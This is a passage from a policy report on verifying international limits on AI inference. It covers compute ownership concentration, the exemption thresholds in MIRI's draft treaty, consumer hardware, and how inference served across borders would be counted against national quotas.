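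None of the outside methods can reliably detect a violation of 10 or 20 percent. The revenue method came within 15 percent of Nvidia's own figures, but those were for worldwide sales by one company that publishes detailed accounts. An estimate for one country also requires knowing where the chips went, which is less certain. The power and spending methods depend on figures that OpenAI disclosed or journalists obtained, and a government that intended to cheat could forbid such disclosures or order false ones. Token counts are far less accurate than any of these methods.

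The public estimates could probably reveal that a country was running five or ten times its permitted capacity on imported chips, because so many sales would be hard to keep out of the sellers' accounts. They would work less well for a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does. To detect a smaller excess, inspectors would have to count the chips inside the declared data centres and check the serial numbers against the manufacturers' records. That could reduce the error at those sites to a few percent, but it would not show how many chips were running elsewhere.

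## Whether inference is concentrating or dispersing

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power were probably using less than half of the AI capacity then running. Whether the largest companies are growing faster than the rest depends on what one counts. If they are, the third premise could become false before a treaty takes effect.

When the Nairobi tenant's letter arrives, an American cloud company may own the chips that wrote it, a startup may be renting them, the building may be in Norway and the model may be Chinese. Inference can therefore be concentrated in four ways:

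- **Few owners.** A small number of companies own most of the chips. Owners know what they bought and where they installed it, so this matters most to a verifier who checks a country's total.
- **Few operators.** A small number of companies run the models, on their own chips or rented ones. Operators have the customer accounts and can record requests, so this matters most for a rule about uses.
- **Few sites.** Most of the chips are in a small number of buildings, which determines how many places inspectors have to visit.
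- **Few models.** A handful of models handle most of the work. This helps a verifier if the weights are closed, but anyone can run a popular open-weight model.

### Five owners and everybody else

Ownership of AI computing capacity is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's capacity in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Its data omit some owners, so the true share may be a little lower.

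The share owned by everyone other than the five hyperscalers fell from 37 to 29 percent, but the amount they owned still rose because the total grew so fast. The world's stock went from about 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million during 2025. Even if the others still had 37 percent at the start of that year, their holdings grew from 2.6 million to 5.8 million by the end. If the stock has now passed 50 million, the five hyperscalers would have to own 88 percent of it to keep the others' holdings from growing. The amount matters more than the share to a verifier looking for a dangerous project, because the project needs a certain number of chips however many others exist.

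The remainder includes Chinese companies and several kinds of smaller owner. Epoch AI thinks the most important of these are probably the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, uses 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents if its chip mix resembled OpenAI's. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are at least dozens more. Research bodies such as the US national laboratories own big clusters, and some ordinary companies buy their own servers to keep control of their data. Epoch has no figure for those companies' servers, which would be the hardest of these to find.

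National AI projects are mostly not a separate group of owners. Epoch finds that companies appear to own most of the chips in these projects, so the category overlaps with the neoclouds. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing supported by governments outside the United States, and such projects made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Nvidia also has an interest in persuading every government that it needs its own chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined appear to contain less computing power than Amazon's single site for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major site in operation.

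The third premise is therefore true of ownership, and the hyperscalers' rising share has not weakened it. But a verifier could easily identify the companies that own much of the capacity outside the hyperscalers.

### How soon two companies could use most of it

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures because they rent nearly everything. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

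The two companies operate a growing share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing faster than the world's stock. In Epoch's illustration of what would happen if this continued, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five.

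Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and small changes to the assumptions change the result greatly. Sales of new capacity have more recently been growing about 2.5 times a year, which would make the stock grow about 2.6 times a year. If the two companies still quadrupled their computing each year, they would have 80 percent of the stock in a little over three years. If they only tripled it, they would have about 41 percent after five. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing four times a year and OpenAI's three times, but this doesn't establish how fast their computing is growing, because the amount of computing a dollar buys also changes.

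Existing contracts and the pace of construction also limit how fast the leading companies can grow. Long contracts already commit much of the world's capacity to other customers, though a rich company can sometimes take it over, as Anthropic did when it rented the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI. Once the leaders have taken over what capacity they can, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch calculates that for them to keep quadrupling after that, worldwide spending on AI data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double every year. The illustration also covers all computing, including research and training, so the two companies could use most of the world's chips without running most of its inference.

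Revenue is more concentrated than computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, when the whole generative AI industry was earning nearly $200 billion a year. No other company that mainly develops models had reached $1 billion in the latest reports. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic are less reliable, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens that cloud companies sell for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms, some of which also have large businesses outside AI, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

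The companies plan to keep growing, but some of their plans are much firmer than others. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, also counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that somebody can cancel. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, so most of this expansion is still uncertain.

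### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Measured in tokens, inference appears to be dispersing quickly. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use models from dozens of laboratories, often with several providers competing to run the same model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. The number of inference providers on the platform rose from 78 to 131. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on a similar service from the software company Vercel rose from 13 percent in April to 56 percent in August.

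Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter and 86 percent on Vercel's service, where Anthropic alone accounts for 64 percent. These figures imply that customers pay about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones on OpenRouter, and about eight times as much on Vercel.

Neither measure shows how much computing the open-weight models use. Token counts probably overstate their share, because many of the popular open-weight models are small and because agents read far more than they write. On OpenRouter, 99 percent of the tokens in agent traffic in October were input, much of it cached. An output token costs a customer 28 times as much as a cached one. Spending probably understates the open-weight share, since the price of a closed model also covers the developer's research and profit. The true share of computing on these platforms is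 probably between the two.

The platforms are also small and unrepresentative. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or about 410 million a second, a twelfth of the five billion estimated for the whole world earlier in the year. Someone who only wants ChatGPT doesn't need a marketplace, so OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who compare models and prices. On the other hand, its data also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

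Firms that specialise in running open-weight models may handle much more traffic than OpenRouter. One, Fireworks, announced at its own conference that it processes over 40 trillion tokens a day with models adapted for customers, which is more than OpenRouter's entire traffic. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion. Lambert also warns that all such measurements are very imprecise, that some of the startups' figures are marketing, and that Amazon and Microsoft do not seem to publish separate figures for open models.

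Although many companies run these models, customers concentrate their use on a few of them. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show a single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processing 77.8 trillion tokens in one week in early December, six times as many as the next model. If its weights were closed, a verifier could get the records from one company. Because they are open, this traffic may be spread over many hosts, and other copies may run where no marketplace can count them. A rule about which models people may run is hardest to verify when a popular model has open weights and many hosts.

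### One company in many buildings

Anthropic is the opposite case, with inference that is concentrated by model and operator but dispersed by chip owner and site. It keeps its weights private, so only Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models run them, but it uses other companies' chips in many places. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic spent years building the software that divides work among its suppliers and four makes of chip. *Anthropic's $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026) reports that one of its smaller suppliers is a Norwegian startup that uses hydroelectric power.

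An outsider would struggle to list the sites. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' financial filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four. Google's parent company refers to Anthropic as "a private company", and SpaceX calls it "Customer B" in one filing. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, a network company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. CoreWeave's connection with Anthropic appears only in press releases and an investor presentation.

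A verifier with legal powers would be in a much better position, because Anthropic must know where its software sends work and whom it pays. The suppliers have their own records of the same chips, so Anthropic could hide a rented site only if the owner also failed to report it. A company that owns everything it uses would not need an outside owner's help to hide a site. Having several owners can therefore help the verifier get a complete list of sites, provided it may question all of them.

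The list would need frequent updating. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. At full delivery the agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month, so a large part of Anthropic's work could move to other buildings between annual declarations.

The sites themselves are easy to see. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus alone provided roughly 40 percent of the capacity that Epoch estimates Anthropic was using. IDC (2026) notes that when Anthropic needed more Nvidia chips in May 2026, it chose a large block of capacity from SpaceX over smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies financing for five data centres and more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for the sites Anthropic is now leasing directly. If all the chips are for those five buildings, each will draw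 about 200 megawatts, twenty times the level at which satellites can detect an undisguised site. Anthropic's computing is spread across dozens of large buildings at most, and a verifier could inspect all of them if the countries concerned agreed.

The Akamai contract is poor evidence that large models are moving from large data centres to the "edge", meaning small sites close to users. Akamai has a distributed network of such sites and will spend about $5.5 billion to expand for the deal. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*, describes the contract as covering work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. CPUs are useful for running the programs that AI agents write and the tools they call.

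Phones and personal computers may be adding to dispersion without anybody measuring it. Running a model entirely on a phone generates no customer bill or marketplace record, so the shares given here all exclude it. Sales of suitable phones show how many people could run such a model, but not how many do. Because these models are weak, leaving them out affects estimates of the number of users more than assessments of danger.

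### What could change the direction

Where companies build large sites depends heavily on how quickly they can get electricity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy calculate that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay double the usual price of power to open a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates come first in their ranking of countries mainly because projects there move fast. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition or slow grid connections could therefore spread large sites over more countries, though the same few companies might still own them.

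Cheaper models could spread inference across more operators, but so far their effect has been mixed. Between January and late November 2026, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent, partly because customers moved to open-weight models that many providers offer. On Vercel's service, however, nine out of ten teams using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to the company's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. A big developer that sells a full range of models can therefore keep customers who want to spend less.

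Privacy rules could disperse inference in either of two ways. If personal data had to stay in the country, the big operators would rent more sites, but their share of the work would not fall. A hospital or bank that could not send data to any outside company would have to run a model on its own servers, which would disperse owners and operators as well.

Chip prices affect the concentration of ownership and of operation differently. Demand has been growing faster than supply. OpenRouter's traffic grew 25-fold in a year, while *The Epoch Brief* reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year. Epoch found that hourly chip rents had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026. High rents favour the operators with the most money but give everyone else a reason to buy chips. If demand collapsed and the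 leaders gave up some of their rented capacity, small operators could rent it cheaply, and fewer of them would need chips of their own.

Agents strengthen the case for buying servers rather than renting them, because they can work day and night. On OpenRouter they accounted for 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. A server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, and renting the same chips at $2.50 an hour each costs $20 an hour. With electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a company whose staff used the server for eight hours a day would recover the purchase price in four and a half years. If agents kept the server busy all the time, the company would need only 18 months, or 14 if rents rose by another 30 percent and the server's price did not. Staff and repairs would lengthen these periods. A company that bought a server instead of renting one would add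 13 kilowatts to its electricity use, and its inference would no longer appear in any cloud company's records.

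## Thresholds and exemptions for small clusters and consumer devices

The fourth premise of the dispersion argument is that nobody can monitor small, foreign or secret sites at acceptable cost. For small sites, negotiators first have to decide which are small enough to exempt.

International limits on AI have to exempt some hardware, because almost any modern computer can run some AI model. If there are 200 million gaming computers in the world and an inspector can visit two homes each working day, or about 500 a year, checking every computer annually would take 400,000 inspectors. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The visits would also achieve little, since an owner could download a model the day after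 an inspection.

The de minimis threshold is the size below which a cluster or device is exempt from declaration. Negotiators could define it by a site's computing power, by its memory, or by the class of device. If they defined it by class, a phone would be exempt however powerful it was.

### Sixteen H100s

Article V of MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, so two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but three in the same building would not. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold in its territory and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. It would then update its register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this onerous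 because cloud customers already work this way.

MIRI chose this number mainly because of how long training would take. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which a training run requires approval. They need two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft prohibits training. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore do a small training run without seeking approval, but a prohibited one would take too long to be practical.

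Another reason for setting the threshold at 16 H100s was to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals owned that many. MIRI also expects enforcement to become harder as the threshold falls, and describes even 16 as "likely to be challenging". But it thinks the agreement's technical body might have to lower the threshold to 8.

MIRI's reasons for setting the threshold at sixteen H100s do not include how much inference those chips can do, which is understandable because its draft lets people keep running existing models. Owners of exempt chips may not combine them into larger clusters, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training, but they may otherwise run whatever they like. A later treaty that limited inference and borrowed this threshold would be using a number chosen for a different purpose.

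### The memory limit of April 2026

The threshold originally counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could have exploited this by hiding thousands of chips in small exempt sites and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

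MIRI therefore added a memory limit. A cluster must now also be declared if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The A100, the H100's predecessor, does less than a third as much arithmetic, but its larger version has the same 80 GB of memory. An exempt site could hold 50 of these under the old rule and can hold only 16 under the new one. MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. There would be tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one might report it.

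The amendment does much less to deter secret inference. Using more sites adds rent and staff, but replicas work independently, so spreading them out reduces performance only slightly. A project that needs only one replica can run at a single site, and perhaps only two people need to know about it.

The memory limit affects which models fit on an exempt site, though this was not its purpose. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, slightly more than an exempt site can hold. Under the old rule, an owner could have run it on sixteen H200s, which have about 2,250 GB of memory in total and do no more arithmetic than sixteen H100s. An exempt site can still hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model at that precision.

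An owner could get around this limit in at least two ways. Rounding Kimi K3's weights to 3 bits would reduce them to about 1,050 GB, probably with a noticeable loss of quality. The owner could also keep some of the weights in the server's ordinary memory, which the limit doesn't count. Williams (2026), in *AI On Your Gaming PC*, describes a program called Strata that runs a model of 125 billion parameters on gaming hardware. At 4 bits the model needs more than 60 GB, about twice the memory of an RTX 5090. But the model uses only ten of its 24,576 experts for each token, so most of the weights can presumably stay in slower memory.

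Newer chip designs may pose further problems. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips rely on SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip, and that the amount of high-bandwidth memory reveals very little about their performance. The amended definition counts "accelerator memory", which would probably include SRAM, but MIRI explains the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory. The final text would have to specify which memory counts.

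### Hundreds of agents below the threshold

Sixteen H100s are rated at 15,824 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations. If the chips achieve 20 percent of their rated speed, an exempt site can generate

15,824 trillion × 0.2 ÷ 64 billion ≈ 50,000 tokens a second.

That is enough for 1,000 agents working at 50 tokens a second each.

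Measured speeds suggest that this is an upper limit:

- **A test on H100s.** At the speed LMSYS measured, sixteen chips would generate 45,000 tokens a second. But separate chips processed the prompts, and the test used more chips than an exempt site may have.
- **A test on B200s.** Seven B200s fit just under the computing threshold. At SemiAnalysis's best speed for Kimi K2.5 on a single server, they would generate about 28,000 tokens a second.
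- **A real service.** Sixteen chips' share of what DeepSeek's service generated in February 2025 is about 17,000 tokens a second. This figure allows for the chips that processed prompts and for hours when demand was low.

An exempt site would therefore support roughly 340 to 900 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The true number is probably towards the lower end, because DeepSeek served its customers at less than half that speed, and serving each user faster reduces a chip's total output.

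Agents that work on long documents or large programs run out of memory first. Two servers that each hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model together have room for the caches of only 28 typical coding sessions, even if the caches are as compact as DeepSeek's. If the servers share one copy, they have room for almost 80. More agents could take turns, since an agent does not need its cache on the chips while it waits for a program to finish.

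Sixteen chips take two years to complete a prohibited training run, but they can run dozens or hundreds of agents as soon as the owner loads the weights. The owner could also build ten exempt sites in ten towns. To show a violation, inspectors would have to find several of them and prove that they were working together.

### When laptops count

A threshold based on the class of device would be easier for the public to understand because it would require no calculation. Astral Codex Ten gives a simple test: an H100 costs $40,000, so any device that costs less does not contain one. Treaty writers would need a more precise test, but the boundary between consumer and data-centre equipment is already blurred.

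Old data-centre chips can end up in private homes. Cockfield (2026), in *Wrangling Datacenter GPUs Into A Desktop*, describes a hobbyist who built some into a desktop computer and argues that they still have plenty of useful life for an average person. Gaming chips can also run large AI models. Ferreira (2026), in *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI*, reports that the owner of an old cryptocurrency-mining machine ran a 120-billion-parameter model on its mismatched graphics cards, which had 72 GB of memory in total. One card had a very slow connection to the rest of the machine, but even that connection ran at only 10 percent of capacity.

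Some ordinary laptops can run the same size of model. According to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), a $6,699 MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory runs OpenAI's largest open-weight model at up to 79 tokens a second. Eleven of these laptops have 1,408 GB of memory in total. If their processors counted as AI chips, a small design studio that bought one laptop for each employee would have to register with an international body.

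MIRI acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. Its definition relies on total computing power to exclude harmless devices, and it can include hardware that was not designed for AI but that people can effectively repurpose. Including such hardware weakens the argument that few individuals can afford to cross the threshold. By the draft's formula, an RTX 5090 gaming chip counts as about 0.42 H100s, so 38 of them come close to the limit of 16 H100s. At $2,500 each, they cost $95,000, less than a fifth of the price of 16 H100s.

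A collector with 39 gaming cards would be over the limit without doing anything a treaty is meant to prevent. Such collections are still rare, but The Information's *GPUs in the Wine Cellar* reports that technology enthusiasts are hoarding AI hardware in their homes.

### Plan A and the world's phones

The AI Futures Project's Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips and leaves consumer devices alone. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. That is 235 to 470 million devices if the world has about 4.7 billion. The Chinese government could conceivably organise this but could not keep it secret.

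The estimate depends on how badly small devices work together. Communication delays and limited memory make each device far less useful for training than one would expect from its rated speed. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run used data-centre chips and reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

Plan A proposes reconsidering the exemption if consumer hardware production were on course to roughly double. Governments could then cap the number of chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Governments could also do both, capping only chips of the old design. At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make that happen sooner.

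The estimate of 5 to 10 percent does not apply to inference. A gaming computer that can hold a model can run it alone, so each one is useful without being linked to millions of others. Someone who rented 10,000 suitable gaming computers, or infected them with malware, could run at least 10,000 agents using about 0.0002 percent of the world's phones and computers. The agents would be weaker than those on a server, since the best models for a gaming chip are probably about a year behind the frontier.

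Redesigned chips would not change this. Running a model takes much less memory and communication than training one, and phones already use AI to improve photographs and recognise speech. Manufacturers would be very reluctant to remove that ability. Plan A's main protection against dangerous inference on consumer devices is therefore its ban on new open-weight models.

### Thresholds for chips, chemicals and plutonium

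US export controls show how a threshold for devices works. Since October 2023, they have rated chips by total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt below 4,800, or about 0.3 H100s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip scored slightly above that, so the company made a slower version for China.

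A rule from January 2026 allows US officials to consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a performance score below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 GB a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not. The memory threshold matters for inference because memory speed limits how fast a chip generates text. Astral Codex Ten reports that chip makers must also check who their customers are, certify the security of the sites and have a laboratory confirm that each chip is no faster than they say. IFP, an American think tank, reports that the exports must also not divert chips from US customers, although the rule includes no method for judging this.

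These rules classify chips one at a time, so they do not limit how many exempt chips a buyer can own. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines what China could do with a large stockpile of gaming chips. It estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as gaming chips at training large models in 2025, and will be about five times as fast by 2035. The stockpile would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power expected from China's own AI chips, but would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. This analysis, too, is about training, and the gap should be smaller for inference with models that fit on one gaming chip, because the slow links between gaming chips would not matter.

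Chemical and nuclear inspectors have used quantity thresholds for decades. The table compares them with the thresholds for chips.

| Rule | What is exempt | Counted for each | What the threshold is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Up to 1 kg of plutonium, or the equivalent in enriched uranium | Country | The material needed for a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, nerve agents and similar | Less than 100 g a year, for research or medicine | Laboratory | The needs of legitimate research |
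| Chemical Weapons Convention, chemicals with large industrial uses | Up to 30 tonnes a year | Plant site | Weapons production on a military scale |
| US export controls, gaming chips | Up to about 0.3 H100s | Chip | Frontier training and military supercomputers |
| MIRI's draft | Up to 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB | Site | A training run of two years |

The nuclear threshold has the firmest basis. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, including what it would lose in manufacturing. The exemption is limited to 1 kg for the whole country, so a government cannot exempt more by opening more laboratories. The IAEA grants the exemption only on request, so it knows where the material is.

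The chemical thresholds allow more danger. A hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, but an army would need tonnes. The convention's negotiators were mainly concerned with armies and wanted medical research to continue. A plant making industrial chemicals has to declare production above 30 tonnes a year, but routine inspections begin only above 200 tonnes.

Inference has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. That amount depends on physics and does not shrink every year, whereas the number of tokens needed for a harmful task depends on the model, the task and the user's skill, and falls as models improve. Negotiators could pick one dangerous task and estimate how much inference it takes, but the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten and would soon be out of date.

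An agreement could also limit the exempt total for a whole country, as nuclear safeguards do. For example, a country might be allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents in exempt clusters. That would prevent a government from setting up thousands of small sites and claiming an exemption for each. But someone would have to count the chips in exempt clusters, which is the work the exemption was meant to avoid.

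### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as chips get cheaper. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. By then, many hobbyists could exceed the threshold with a single purchase, and governments would have to monitor them or raise the threshold.

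The number of chips that fit under the threshold is already shrinking. It was sixteen for the H100 and is seven for the B200, so a standard server with eight B200s must be declared. With Nvidia's newer 288 GB chips, the memory limit allows only four. This makes the rule somewhat easier to enforce, because most new AI servers will exceed the threshold as sold. It also means an exempt site can be a single machine small enough to fit under a desk.

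Total exempt capacity may also grow. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If exempt clusters always held 1 percent of it, their capacity would grow at the same rate. With 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, 1 percent is 500,000, enough for about 31,000 sites of the maximum size.

Better models have a larger effect than cheaper chips. Astral Codex Ten says that the price of a token falls about fortyfold a year, presumably for answers of similar quality. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of 28 comes from smaller models, better software and perhaps lower profits. If all of it came from better models and software, negotiators would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100s to about 0.6 after one year to keep an exempt site's useful output constant.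 That is slightly more than one RTX 5090. The true improvement is probably smaller, because cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in practice. But even if each chip's useful output only tripled every year, the threshold would have to fall to the same level after three years.

Training thresholds also become outdated, though more slowly. If better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, a model that takes an exempt site two years to train today would take the same site 27 days to train three years from now. MIRI's draft restricts AI research partly to prevent this.

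Some people think training thresholds are already failing. Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (5 December 2026), backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to train similar models. Plan A, in particular, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may have needed more operations.

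MIRI's threshold would still prevent a run of 10^26 operations at any one exempt site, since sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to complete it. Even with no losses from slow connections, about 200 exempt sites would have to work together for a year.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so regular reductions would require both to agree each time. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty, which would then continue unless both governments agreed to stop them.

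### What a lower threshold would cost

Reducing MIRI's threshold from 16 to 8 H100s would lengthen a prohibited training run from two years to four. It would also halve the amount of inference each exempt site could run, but one server could still hold a model with a trillion parameters. Negotiators would have to lower the memory limit below the size of particular models' weights to stop those models from fitting.

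| Memory limit | Example of a model that no longer fits at 4 bits | Who would have to register |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 GB | Kimi K3 | Owners of more than sixteen H100s |
| 500 GB | Amazon Ergo | Owners of a single server with eight H100s |
| 60 GB | gpt-oss-120b | Owners of one H100 and, if laptops count, of a 128 GB laptop |
| 16 GB | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | Owners of the better gaming computers |

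A limit of 500 GB might be worth considering. It would affect companies, universities and a few rich enthusiasts. Clusters under the limit could not run the strongest open-weight models now available unless their owners compressed the models further or also used ordinary memory. Part of the burden would fall on organisations with good reasons for keeping their own servers. If a hospital had to move its chips into a monitored data centre, its patients' records would leave the building too. If it kept the server on site and admitted inspectors instead, they would need a way to check the server without seeing the records.

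The two lowest limits would bring inspectors into private homes. Many countries require a court order for such inspections, and owning a fast computer is not evidence of a crime. The limits would also be very hard to enforce, because a gaming computer uses little electricity and looks the same whether it is running a game or a model. People planning something dangerous would not register, so the register would list mostly harmless machines.

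Governments could instead copy the two thresholds of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requiring registration for small clusters and inspections only for larger ones. MIRI's draft already includes a weak version of this, requiring governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. MIRI considered requiring registration of all such sales but left that out, partly because it expects few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to US rules for controlled medicines, under which pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The medicines stay cheap, but doctors and patients find the paperwork extremely annoying.

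A register of sales would help inspectors notice a buyer who was collecting chips for several exempt sites. It would cost much less than visiting those sites and would not reveal what anyone used the chips for. It would miss chips sold before the treaty and unreported resales. It would also do nothing about a buyer who stayed within the limit and ran a few hundred agents on one exempt cluster.

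## Inference served across borders

Foreign sites make the fourth premise harder to answer than small sites do, because a state could respect a limit at home and have its inference done abroad. Even an ordinary request can involve several countries. Suppose the Nairobi tenant, in Kenya, uses an American inference provider that runs a Chinese developer's published model weights on chips in Malaysia. If each of these countries had accepted an inference quota, the treaty would have to specify which quota the letter counts against.

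### Whose quota?

| The letter counts against the country of | In this case | What escapes | What may count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips | Malaysia | Inference that a country buys from non-parties | Almost nothing |
| The operator | United States | Operators based in non-parties | Rented chips, if landlord and tenant both report them |
| The user | Kenya | Users who hide behind a reseller | Companies with offices in several countries |
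| The model's developer | China | Copies that the developer knows nothing about | Models that one company builds on another's |

A quota is easiest to check if it is based on where chips are located, because each chip is in only one place at a time and inspectors can count it without knowing who is using it. But such a quota limits what a country hosts, which may differ greatly from what its government and companies use. A state that had reached its quota could rent chips abroad, and if those chips were in a country outside the agreement, they would not count against anyone's quota.

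Counting by operator attributes inference to the company that has the customer accounts. The treaty would have to define "operator", because the American provider and the owner of the Malaysian data centre both have records of the same chips. A company can also move its headquarters to a country outside the treaty much faster than it can move a data centre. Counting by ultimate parent company makes it harder to avoid the limits this way, but it requires reliable ownership records.

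A government that worries about what a rival can do would probably prefer to count chips by user, but chips are hard to divide among users. A single replica of a model can serve many people in the same batch, so the provider would have to convert each customer's tokens into a share of its chips. It would also have to decide whose total includes the spare chips it keeps for busy hours.

Counting by developer could work for a closed model, whose developer can require reports from every company that runs it. It fails for the model in this example, because the Chinese developer cannot know that the letter exists.

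Mixing the rules causes larger errors than any one of them. Suppose a country hosts 400,000 H100s and a quarter of them serve customers in a neighbouring country that has none. Counting by location gives 400,000 and zero, while counting by user gives 300,000 and 100,000, and both totals are correct. If each government may choose the rule that gives it the lower count, the host reports 300,000, its neighbour reports zero, and 100,000 chips go uncounted. If each must report everything it hosts or uses, the two reports add up to 500,000.

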